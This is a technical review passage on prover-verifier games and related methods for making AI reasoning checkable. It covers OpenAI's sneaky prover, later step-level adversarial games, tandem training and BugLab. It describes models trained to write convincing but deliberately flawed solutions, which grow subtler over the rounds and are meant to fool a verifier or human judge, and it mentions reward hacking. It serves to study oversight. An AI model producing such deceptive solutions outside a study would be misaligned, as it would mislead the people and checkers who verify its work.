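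A separate test used errors closer to those a verifier would meet in use. The team took solutions from the helpful prover, half correct and half incorrect, and had the verifier pick the one it rated most convincing. The incorrect solutions contained natural errors, since the helpful prover was trained to solve problems correctly. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often, even when choosing among many. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, and the later solutions may simply have been easier to judge.

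The results cannot show how much of the verifier's improvement came from the sneaky prover's flaws, because the training mixture always contained natural errors from the starting prover and, after round 0, from the helpful prover too. The team could have settled this by training a verifier for the same time on natural errors alone and comparing it with the final verifier on the same set of natural errors, but they did not.

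### What the flaws looked like

Kirchner and colleagues report that early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws. In one example from late in round 0, John takes three exams in three hours. He spends 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second, and the question is how long he spends on the third. The answer is 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. The sneaky prover correctly gives 90 minutes for the second exam, but then makes three obvious errors. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

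In an example from late in round 3, Tom and Jerry are painting three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost equally. The sneaky prover correctly adds the areas and explains that they must round up because shops don't sell part of a gallon. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 when it is 2.875. In its solution, they therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the false quotient, and a hurried reader who doesn't repeat the division will probably miss the error.

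The sneaky prover is less careful in another late example, also from round 3, where it has to count the days from November 1 to February 28. It states that November has 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28, and gets 14. Later it divides 70 by 75 and gets 16.67. Its final answer is 17 trees, and the correct answer is 8. A verifier that gave this solution a high score was still missing very basic errors.

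To look beyond individual examples, the team had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. In every round, the lowest-rated portion of a wrong solution scored very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw. The average rating across portions rose, which means that sneaky solutions from later rounds tended to go wrong in one place instead of throughout.

A capable model trying to solve a problem correctly can also make a single mistake in otherwise sound work, but not necessarily the same kinds of mistakes as the sneaky prover, or as often. The prover could already solve many of these problems, so it was unlikely to write that 45 + 90 is 110 by accident. Such errors may have appeared because the verifier, which was a thousand times smaller, often didn't check the addition, so a false sum was enough to fool it. The team also had GPT-4 rate wrong solutions from the starting prover,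 which were natural errors, but they do not discuss how the two kinds compare.

OpenAI's summary of the work gives an earlier attempt at the problem about Shawna's father, whose age is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover sets the problem up correctly but multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. By round 3, its arithmetic is right but it uses the wrong multiplier for Shawna's age. These two attempts are at most weak evidence of a shift from slips in calculation to errors in understanding the question, which are harder to find by checking sums. The paint problem, also from round 3, is a counterexample, and the team did not count the types of error.

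### Two studies with people

The team ran two studies in which people judged solutions. The larger and better one did not include the sneaky prover's work at all.

In this main study, 75 people judged solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the starting prover, and a prover trained for correctness alone. For each problem and prover, the team picked up to one correct and one incorrect solution and assigned them to judges at random. Judges had 45 seconds per solution, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements.

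People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the starting prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The team describes the transfer from a small verifier to people as surprising.

In each round, the team left out every problem for which 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, which was about a third of the problems. A prover that improves will start to solve some problems every time, and those problems will then be left out, so people may not have judged quite the same problems in each round.

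The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people, who had one minute per solution. They saw solutions from each round in order over a month, from round 0 onward. They labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell from round to round.

If the judges grew tired or careless over the month, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had not changed. Practice would have raised their accuracy and could have hidden part of a real decline. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that one or the other affected the results and call the pilot "potentially flawed", but the abstract of their paper reports the decline without this warning. The pilot also included solutions from a prover trained only to raise the verifier's score, and the judges' accuracy on those did not change significantly over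 three rounds, which is weak evidence against tiredness as the whole explanation. With so few people and no random order, the pilot does little more than justify a proper study.

Attackers needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds, and the flaws in sneaky solutions became more localized, according to GPT-4's ratings. But neither study measured whether people find these flaws harder to spot than natural errors.

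### The legibility tax

In the main study, the team also trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several different ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

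The helpful prover avoided this, but its accuracy improved about half as much as that of a prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 paper by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of the Korean university KAIST, gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. This gap is known as the legibility tax.

The tax may be avoidable. In these experiments, the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. False starts and repeated checks help with working out an answer but make for a poor explanation. Kirchner and colleagues recognized this and suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into a readable proof. They also pointed out that they could have stopped the training for correctness earlier, when the prover's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled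 way to choose when to stop.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee built the two-model version. A solver, trained only for correctness, works out an answer. A faithful translator then rewrites the solver's working as a clear solution with the same final answer. An opposing sneaky translator writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It also receives the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The verifier sees solutions from both translators.

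The change lets them define a checkable solution without requiring the solver to be right every time. For a problem *x*, let *s* be the solver's output, *τ*(*s*) the faithful translation, and *v* the verifier's score between 0 and 1. Their theorem concerns three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** *τ*(*s*) always has the same final answer as *s*.
- **Completeness:** if *τ*(*s*) is correct, then *v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*)) = 1.
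- **Soundness:** if any solution *z* is wrong, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

A wrong answer from the solver breaks none of these conditions as long as the verifier rejects it.

The verifier's utility is the same as before, with the translators in place of the provers. The translators share the reward

*R*_T = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*)), *f*)] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *τ*′(*s*, *y*)), 1 − *c*)]

Here *τ*′ is the sneaky translator and *y* is the true answer. The value *f* is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer, and *c* is 1 if the sneaky translation is correct; each is 0 otherwise. The reward *r* satisfies the same two conditions as in the original game. By the theorem, a verifier and a faithful translator have all three properties if and only if, together with some sneaky translator, they form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

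The new part of the proof deals with problems that the solver gets wrong. Suppose the solver gives the age of Shawna's father as 15, when he is 45. Both translators then have to write solutions that reach a wrong answer. Suppose also that a translation's reward is 1 + *v* if it fits its role, where *v* is the verifier's score, and 0 if it does not. A sound verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0, so the faithful translator receives 1 for a solution that reaches 15. Switching to 45 would raise the verifier's score but reduce the reward to 0, because the answer would no longer match the solver's. The sneaky translator receives 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for 45. Neither translator can increase its reward by changing its solution, and the verifier already has a loss of zero.

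The proof of the other direction is much like that of Theorem 1. It adds one step, which shows that if the faithful translator had changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by changing it back. The theorem also has the same limits as Theorem 1, so it gives no reason to expect the sneaky translator's final flaws to be subtle.

Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI's. Llama-2-7b-chat, with seven billion parameters, served as the solver and translators, and Qwen2-1.5B served as the verifier. They used 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, half for each side, with 16 solver outputs per problem. As in the original, the models restarted from their base versions in each of eight rounds. The verifier trained on solutions from all rounds so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.

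Their practical reward resembles Signed Relative Convincingness but is stricter. A sneaky solution loses 2 if it is correct, however convincing it is, or if it is wrong and scores below its batch's average. It earns a positive reward only if it is wrong and scores above average. The faithful translator's reward also differs from the one in the theorem, because when the solver is wrong, an above-average score lowers the translator's reward instead of raising it.

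| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so even an untrained translator that followed instructions would score about as well as the solver. The accuracy figures show that the design works as intended. The tax has gone only if the translations are also easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people.

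The published outputs cover one problem, which asks for the total number of books borrowed from a library. Readers borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. At round 0, the faithful translator writes out every step in full. By round 8, its text is shorter and tidier, but it works out the 42 and the 126 and then gives "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition that a reader would need to check.

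The sneaky translator changed more. At round 0, when it was prompted but not yet trained, it found the correct total, wrote that there had been a mistake, added 42 again to get 210, and wrote that the verifier would be convinced. By round 8, it gave the 42 and the 126 and stopped there, with 126 as its answer. The two translators' final texts are almost the same except for the last number, so a verifier can tell them apart only by doing the addition.

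Llama-2-7b-chat also answered 126 when it tried to solve the problem before any training, because it too worked out today's books but left out yesterday's. In this case, training replaced a planted flaw that no reader would take for an honest mistake with a learned flaw that matches a natural error by the same base model. This is one example that the authors chose to print, and they do not remark on the match. A systematic comparison could measure how often a sneaky model's wrong answers coincide with the untrained model's wrong answers to the same problems.

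### The attempt to reproduce the original game

The 22.3% in the table comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the OpenAI training, which they ran for comparison. Like OpenAI, they found that later verifiers were harder for the sneaky prover to fool, and that the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after a certain number of steps. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data. According to OpenAI, the training is meant to end when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier, but by then the helpful prover in this run was getting more than three-quarters of the problems wrong.

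The legibility tax was therefore much larger than in the original. The helpful prover gained 12.7 percentage points over the base model, which was about 27% of the solver's 47.4-point gain instead of half. Many differences between the experiments could explain this. Kim and Lee used weaker models, different prompts, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and a verifier loss that judged solutions one at a time instead of in pairs. They also gave the sneaky prover the true answer, because training was otherwise too slow. They suggest that their helpful prover may have done worse because it could not reason privately before writing its solution. If so, letting the prover reason first might reduce the tax.

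Nobody appears to have published a full replication of the OpenAI experiment, with a trained sneaky prover and human judges. Later papers, such as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), tend to cite the human result without repeating the study. Hammond and Adam-Day borrowed the practice of retraining both models from scratch in every round, but in their test on code, a prompted model planted the bugs. The GSM8K results on sneaky provers thus come from two groups, one of which used models whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed.

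### Other ways to keep solutions readable

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about correctness more widely in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To measure how well the reasoning stood on its own, they deleted the answer from it and asked GPT-4o-mini to supply one, with and without seeing the puzzle. If the two answers agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, and rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

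Training for correctness often, but not always, harms legibility. Yu and colleagues think the harm occurs because a model can learn many of these puzzles without using its written reasoning, so rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning legible. When they added a reward for sufficiency and another for reasoning that affects the model's answer, both measures improved and accuracy stayed as high as before. However, the sufficiency measure only tests whether a reader can recover the model's answer, so a fluent sneaky solution would pass.

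A comparison of already trained models gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models the beginning of each trace and recorded how often those models reached the correct answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The models differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation cannot show that rewarding correctness made their reasoning less helpful.

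Another approach makes solutions readable without a sneaky prover or a trained verifier. In *tandem training*, a strong model and a weaker, frozen one write each solution together, taking over from each other at random. The strong model is rewarded only if the joint solution is correct, so it has to write in a way its partner can continue. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM8K with versions of Llama-2. The strong model had learned the special arithmetic notation in GSM8K's reference solutions, but its partner did not use it. Within 20 updates, the share of the strong model's solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero, and it remained more accurate than its partner.

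The solutions that Kirchner and colleagues published, from both the helpful and the sneaky prover, are full of the same notation. Their verifier was trained on solutions written this way, so it would not have learned to penalize the notation. Legibility therefore depends on the reader used in training, whether that reader is a judge or a partner.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Working alone, the tandem-trained model did about as well as one trained only for correctness. When each had to alternate reasoning steps with the weaker model, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score (the share of problems solved within four attempts), while the model trained only for correctness kept 94.3%. By this measure, tandem training made the model easier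 to follow with almost no loss of accuracy.

A solution can be easy to continue without being easy to check. Jiao and colleagues caution that a weaker partner may succeed by correcting errors or reasoning independently, without understanding what the strong model wrote. Tandem training also produces no deliberately flawed solutions, so the partner never sees one, and it trains no verifier. It can therefore replace the helpful prover but not the sneaky one. If readable solutions are the only goal, a sneaky prover may be unnecessary. The case for training one depends on how much its flawed solutions improve the verifier.

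## Games played over a single reasoning step

In OpenAI's game, the sneaky prover writes a whole solution, and the answer key shows only that something in it is wrong. In several later games, the sneaky prover starts from a correct solution and rewrites one step or a short passage. The right and wrong versions are identical up to the rewritten part, so a verifier can rely less on differences in length or layout, and the researchers know where the flaw is.

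That knowledge is valuable because people are slow to label single steps, and automatic labeling has worked poorly. A common automatic method has a model continue from a step many times and labels the step bad if few continuations reach the right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that existing verifiers, several trained in roughly this way, did worse than one they trained on human labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatic labels scored very low on ProcessBench.

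Three groups have tried to get better labels by corrupting steps they already believed to be correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a critic this way in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic, 2025). Juneja and colleagues trained a process reward model, though their convergence theorem describes an idealized version of their game. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), had a single model corrupt its own reasoning and learn to recover.

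| | Chen and colleagues | Juneja and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | A sneaky prover and a critic, both from Qwen2.5-7B | A sneaky prover and a verifier, both from Llama-3.1-8B | One model in both roles, as corrupter and solver |
| Text the sneaky prover edits | One step of a model's correct solution | One step of a reference solution | About a tenth of the model's own correct reasoning |
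| Test for a flaw | A solver usually succeeds from the original step and never from the altered one | Fixed rules compare the altered step with the original | None, apart from the solver's final answer |
| Sneaky prover's reward | +1 if the flaw passes the test and fools the critic, −1 otherwise | +1 if the step is wrong and accepted, 0 if wrong and rejected, −1 if still correct | 1 if the solver's final answer is wrong, 0 if it is right |
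| Opponent's reward | +1 for a right judgement, −1 for a wrong one | +1 for a right judgement, −1 for a wrong one | 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong |

### Where the flaws come from

Before giving their sneaky prover any reward, Chen and colleagues trained it to reproduce mistakes that another model had made. They took the mistakes from PRM800K, an OpenAI collection of about 800,000 solution steps that GPT models wrote and people marked right or wrong. It includes many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. GPT-4 received each pair, picked one of five error types (faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach), and explained how to turn the right step into the wrong one. The team then fine-tuned the sneaky prover on 13,000 of these explanations.

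The critic's training began similarly. A reasoning model wrote long judgements of steps from PRM800K, a GPT-4 model shortened them, and the team kept about 21,800 that agreed with the human labels. Only the rounds of play that follow do without human step labels, though Chen and colleagues describe their method as eliminating the need for them.

One example asks for the binary number 1011001 in base 4. The correct step combines the digits into 1121. The sneaky prover writes that it will make a calculation error and then gives 11121, with an extra 1, and the critic catches the error.

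Juneja and colleagues' sneaky prover alters steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, rather than starting from recorded mistakes. Its flaws therefore appear in the prose of a worked solution, which may differ from the prose around a model's natural errors.

Li and colleagues began with 7,500 MATH problems and kept those that their model solved in all four attempts. They cut one of its correct solutions at the start, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had the sneaky prover rewrite roughly the next tenth of the solution. If that passage contains numbers, the prompt tells the sneaky prover to change those and not to add new sentences. One suggested edit changes 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. Training can teach the model which edits do the most damage, but a model that obeys the prompt can't invent a new misreading of the problem and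 argue for it. By default, the team also left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they relied mostly on the prompt to keep the edits natural.

### Deciding that a step is wrong

Self-Play Critic uses a solver to label steps. The solver, one of three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, writes a correct solution, and the sneaky prover rewrites a randomly chosen step. The same solver then continues the solution several times from each version of the step. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. About 90% of their training data comes from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts.

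This is a stricter form of the automatic labelling that had done poorly before. It compares two versions of the same step, so a hard problem alone can't make the altered step look bad. But it still measures whether the altered step makes the solver fail more often, not whether the step is false, so a true but distracting statement could pass the test. A harmless step could also pass by chance. If the solver continued only four times from a step where it succeeds half the time, it would fail all four times in one case out of 16.

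The test also discards false steps that the solver can recover from, and natural errors are often of this kind. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions that reached the right final answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. A critic trained on the flaws that pass the test therefore gets little practice with errors that leave the final answer correct.

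Juneja and colleagues use a rule-based oracle, a program that labels the altered step by comparing it with the original. It starts with four filters that keep the edit close:

- The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original.
- Its similarity to the original, according to a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, must be between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.
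- It can't be an exact copy.
- Its edit distance, which measures how many characters have to change, must be at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The oracle then checks whether the two versions are algebraically equivalent and give the same values, when it can extract formulas from them. It also uses rules to detect division by zero and other illegal operations, theorems applied outside their conditions, mismatched units, and symbols that have changed meaning.

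These rules take little compute and don't rely on another language model to judge the reasoning. But they can treat a correct rewrite as wrong because it differs from the original. For example, if a step gives the chance of an odd number as 1/3, a rewrite that gives the chance of an even number as 2/3 may be equally correct, even though the numbers don't match. The algebraic and numerical tests also return no result when a step contains nothing they can evaluate, which makes errors in verbal reasoning harder to certify.

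Li and colleagues avoid having to label steps, because neither role's training depends on whether the passage is false. The sneaky prover succeeds if the solver ends with a wrong answer, so it gets the same reward for a false equation as for a true remark that misleads the solver. This suits their aim of training a solver to withstand any kind of bad context, but it makes the passages less reliable as examples of mistakes.

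### Testing on natural errors

ProcessBench, PRM800K and DeltaBench all contain natural errors, so they can show whether practice on learned flaws helps a critic to catch them.

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. At least three experts had to agree on the first wrong step, or agree that there was none. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the most debatable errors.

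DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers much longer reasoning. It contains 1,236 solutions from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, 562 of them in mathematics. These models try ideas, recheck them and start again, and their solutions averaged about 4,400 tokens (pieces of words). People with master's degrees or doctorates labelled the solutions section by section. The best model tested at the time, a version of GPT-4, scored only 40.8% on a measure that combines the share of faulty sections it found with the share of sections it flagged that were faulty.

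Chen and colleagues simplified all three tests by showing the critic a problem, the preceding steps and one further step, and asking whether that step was correct. Half the steps were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Round 0 in the table is the critic after supervised training but before it played against the sneaky prover.

| Test | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
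| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

On ProcessBench, the base model scored 62.8% with prompting alone. Supervised training added 8.0 points and the game added another 6.9, bringing the critic to 77.7%. It outscored a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size (75.2%) and GPT-4o (70.1%). Since the critic had already trained on human-labelled natural errors, training on the learned flaws seems to have taught it something more that transfers to natural errors by many other models.

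Like OpenAI's experiment, this one has no comparison with equal training on natural errors alone, so some or all of the 6.9 points could come from the extra training itself or from seeing correct steps by new solvers. Round 2 also pitted the newer sneaky prover against the original critic to make the contest more even, so the rounds differ in more than the number of flaws.

On DeltaBench, the critic's average score rose by 5.6 points from round 0 to round 2, although it caught fewer errors. The test has 771 wrong steps and 771 correct ones. At round 0, the critic caught about 493 of the wrong steps and wrongly objected to about 417 of the correct ones. By round 2, it caught about 407 wrong steps and objected to about 245 correct ones. The average rose because the critic raised 172 fewer false alarms and missed only 86 more errors.

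The final critic was better at telling right steps from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If the round 0 critic had withdrawn objections at random until it objected to as few correct steps as the final one, it would have kept 59% of its objections and caught only 38% of the wrong steps. The final critic caught 52.8%. Chen and colleagues also claim that play progressively improves error detection, but on DeltaBench that is true only if error detection includes leaving correct steps alone. The round 0 critic found more of the mistakes in long reasoning, but it also raised many more false alarms.

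On PRM800K, by contrast, the share of wrong steps the critic caught rose by 2.7 points after two rounds, while the share of correct steps it accepted rose by 7.0 points. The test has 1,341 wrong steps, so the critic caught about 36 more of them. PRM800K is also the test closest to the critic's supervised training. Chen and colleagues do not split the ProcessBench scores this way, so the gain there could come from catching more errors, raising fewer false alarms, or both.

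Juneja and colleagues also tested their verifier on part of PRM800K. It had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the verifiers they compared, so its lead did not come only from flagging errors less often. They did not report its scores at successive stages of the game, which would have shown what the sneaky prover contributed.

### Whether the solvers do better

A critic can also guide a solver as it writes. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the solver writes one step, the critic judges it, and the solver tries again if the critic rejects it, up to five times. False alarms make the solver replace good steps, so the change on DeltaBench might be an advantage here.

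The critic raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 47.0% to 54.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 87.7% to 92.3% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the first two models improved slightly, but the distilled model fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

The team also let each solver make five attempts and took the most common answer. With the critic's help, Qwen2.5-32B reached 85.2% on MATH500 this way, compared with 82.0% without it. A verifier trained on PRM800K's natural errors reached 84.6% with the same kind of vote. For the other two solvers, Self-Play Critic led that verifier by a little over two points. These leads are modest, and the two systems also differ in their base models and in how they guide the solver. Chen and colleagues do not report results for solvers guided by the round 0 critic, so the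 solver gains can't be credited to the sneaky prover in particular.

Juneja and colleagues compared their verifier with ReST-MCTS, which trains on steps labelled through a tree search over possible continuations. They report an average lead of 3.4 percentage points for their verifier across five tests and four solvers. But several printed averages don't match the scores beside them, and recalculating from those scores gives a lead of 2.3 points.

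| Test | Solvers guided by ReST-MCTS | Solvers guided by the adversarially trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

*Each figure is the plain average of the published scores for four solvers.*

There was no gain on MATH500, the test most like the training data, and the largest gain was 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. Juneja and colleagues report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, but the scores differ by only 3.1. The AIME25 and AMC columns may also be swapped, because the prompting baselines' scores under AMC are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and AIME25 has 30 problems. A swap would not change the overall average.

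One of the errors affects Juneja and colleagues' argument that verifiers trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers grow. As evidence, they cite ReST-MCTS scoring 7.6 points below a prompting method with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 solver. That gap relies on a reported average of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS, but its five scores average 79.9%. ReST-MCTS beats the prompting method on four of the five tests, and no weighting of the tests could put it 7.6 points behind.

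The verifier looks more useful as a source of reward. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model trained with this reward reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using a reward for final answers alone. On JEEBench the three scores were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. Training the verifier against a sneaky prover might matter more here than when the verifier only guides a finished model, because a model in training can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes (reward hacking).

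Results outside mathematics were mixed. On science problems from SciBench, the adversarially trained verifier beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. But with the smallest solver, a prompting method that needs no trained verifier scored 47.6%, compared with 43.2% for the adversarially trained verifier.

The comparison with ReST-MCTS is also a poor test of whether flaws need to be learned, because the two methods differ in the sources of both their steps and their labels. Juneja and colleagues also ran a baseline with fixed hard negatives, which comes closer to isolating that question.

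### Learning to recover from a flaw

Li and colleagues ask the solver to continue from the corrupted passage and still reach the right answer, rather than to judge a step. The solver rarely recovers at first, so they add a second kind of training. The model sees the clean and corrupted passages side by side and writes a repair of one to four sentences. It then learns to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage.

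For the main test, GPT-5 corrupted solutions to GSM8K problems that each model could already solve reliably. The four models recovered in 12% to 15% of cases before training and 96% to 99% afterwards. Their accuracy on ordinary GSM8K questions also rose by 4.5 to 11.6 points.

Li and colleagues also compared sources of corruption on the full benchmark, which includes problems the models could not always solve. In one version, the sneaky prover received no updates and only followed its prompt. In another, GPT-5 wrote the corruptions used in training. Both produced planted flaws, and all three versions included the training on repairs.

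| Model | Before training | Untrained sneaky prover | GPT-5 | Trained sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8% | 30.8% | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2% | 23.1% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 33.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 40.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

Training the sneaky prover gave much better results than leaving it unchanged. Its flaws had an advantage of only 2.7 to 4.7 points over GPT-5's, but this is still impressive because GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions in the test, which should have favoured models trained on its flaws. The results suggest that learned flaws can replace those of a much stronger model, and show that planted flaws from a capable enough model can provide most of the benefit.

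The pattern was similar on MR-GSM8K, where a model has to judge a given solution, find its first wrong step and explain the mistake. Models trained on learned flaws scored 2.9 to 4.2 points higher than those trained on GPT-5's flaws, and final scores ranged from 43.7% for the smallest model to 72.7% for the largest. Training in recovering from flaws therefore carried over to a task much closer to verification.

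Li and colleagues also tested each model on its own natural errors. They collected GSM8K questions that the model had answered wrongly, showed it the failed solution, told it that the solution was incorrect, and asked for a correction. The models corrected 6% to 11% of these answers after training, up from between 0.2% and 4.2%. They were still far from reliable at correcting their own mistakes, despite a 96% to 99% recovery rate on inserted flaws, although the comparison is partly unfair because the recovery test used questions the model reliably solves.

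### A closer look at the flaws

Over two rounds, the sneaky prover's edits in Self-Play Critic became more damaging and harder for the original critic to catch. The share of edits that passed the solver test rose from 21.5% to 33.6%, and the share of those that fooled the original critic rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. Neither figure measures whether the edits became more like natural errors.

A rough first step would be to compare how often each type of error occurs in the sneaky prover's solutions and in DeltaBench, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often their prover chose each type. In the mathematics part of DeltaBench, He and colleagues classified 25.3% of the errors as faulty reasoning, 15.7% as misunderstandings and 15.4% as miscalculations. The five types offered to the sneaky prover include close counterparts of all three, but leave out some errors in long reasoning that He and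 colleagues also record, such as faulty reflection and faulty summaries.

Juneja and colleagues show how one flaw changed during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double; if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll, which is 2/9. The step to corrupt gives the probability of an odd first roll as 1/3 and of an even one as 2/3.

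After 500 training steps, the sneaky prover writes that there are three odd numbers but lists only two. After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles every face when the first roll is odd. After 3,000, it works out both versions of the die correctly and finds a 2/6 chance of a 2 on one and a 1/6 chance on the other, but it weights the two cases equally to get 1/4, when the second should have twice the weight. A student could easily make that mistake, and a reader checking only the arithmetic would miss it.

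The method is meant to produce this progression, but the progression shown here comes from one problem. The two later examples also replace nearly the whole step, which the oracle's limit on edit distance should have prevented, so it is unclear how the sneaky prover earned reward for them.

The verifier often failed to notice when a solution applied a theorem outside its conditions. For example, it accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their sneaky prover struggled to produce errors of this kind, perhaps because the model was too small. They found that using a 13-billion-parameter model for the sneaky prover helped more than using one for the verifier, and suggest that a larger prover exposes the verifier to a wider range of errors. That model, Llama-2-13B, is also from an older generation,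 so it may simply have made different errors. None of the three groups tested these explanations directly by counting the kinds of flaws their sneaky provers wrote and comparing them with natural errors on the same problems.

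## Evidence from software, where real bugs are on record

Software is a better place to compare learned flaws with natural errors because code repositories record every change, including both the faulty and corrected versions of code when someone fixes a bug. Many projects also have tests, which run the code and check its output. If an edit makes a passing test fail, it has broken something. The failure doesn't show whether the edit resembles a mistake a programmer would make, so researchers still have to compare it with recorded bugs.

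### Bugs chosen to be hard to find

In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained two models against each other on Python code, in a system called BugLab. The selector, which acts as the sneaky prover, inserts a bug into a function. The detector, which acts as the verifier, must decide whether the function contains a bug and, if so, find and repair it. The selector can only choose from a fixed set of small edits: using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, changing an operator such as < to >, or changing a common value such as 0 or True.

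The two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

max over *S*, min over *D*, of E[*L*(*D*, code with a bug chosen by *S*)]

*S* is the selector, *D* is the detector, and *L* is the detector's loss in predicting the edit that would undo the bug. In practice, the selector proposes five edits to each function, and the detector trains on all five along with the original. The selector then trains to pick whichever edit gave the detector the highest loss.

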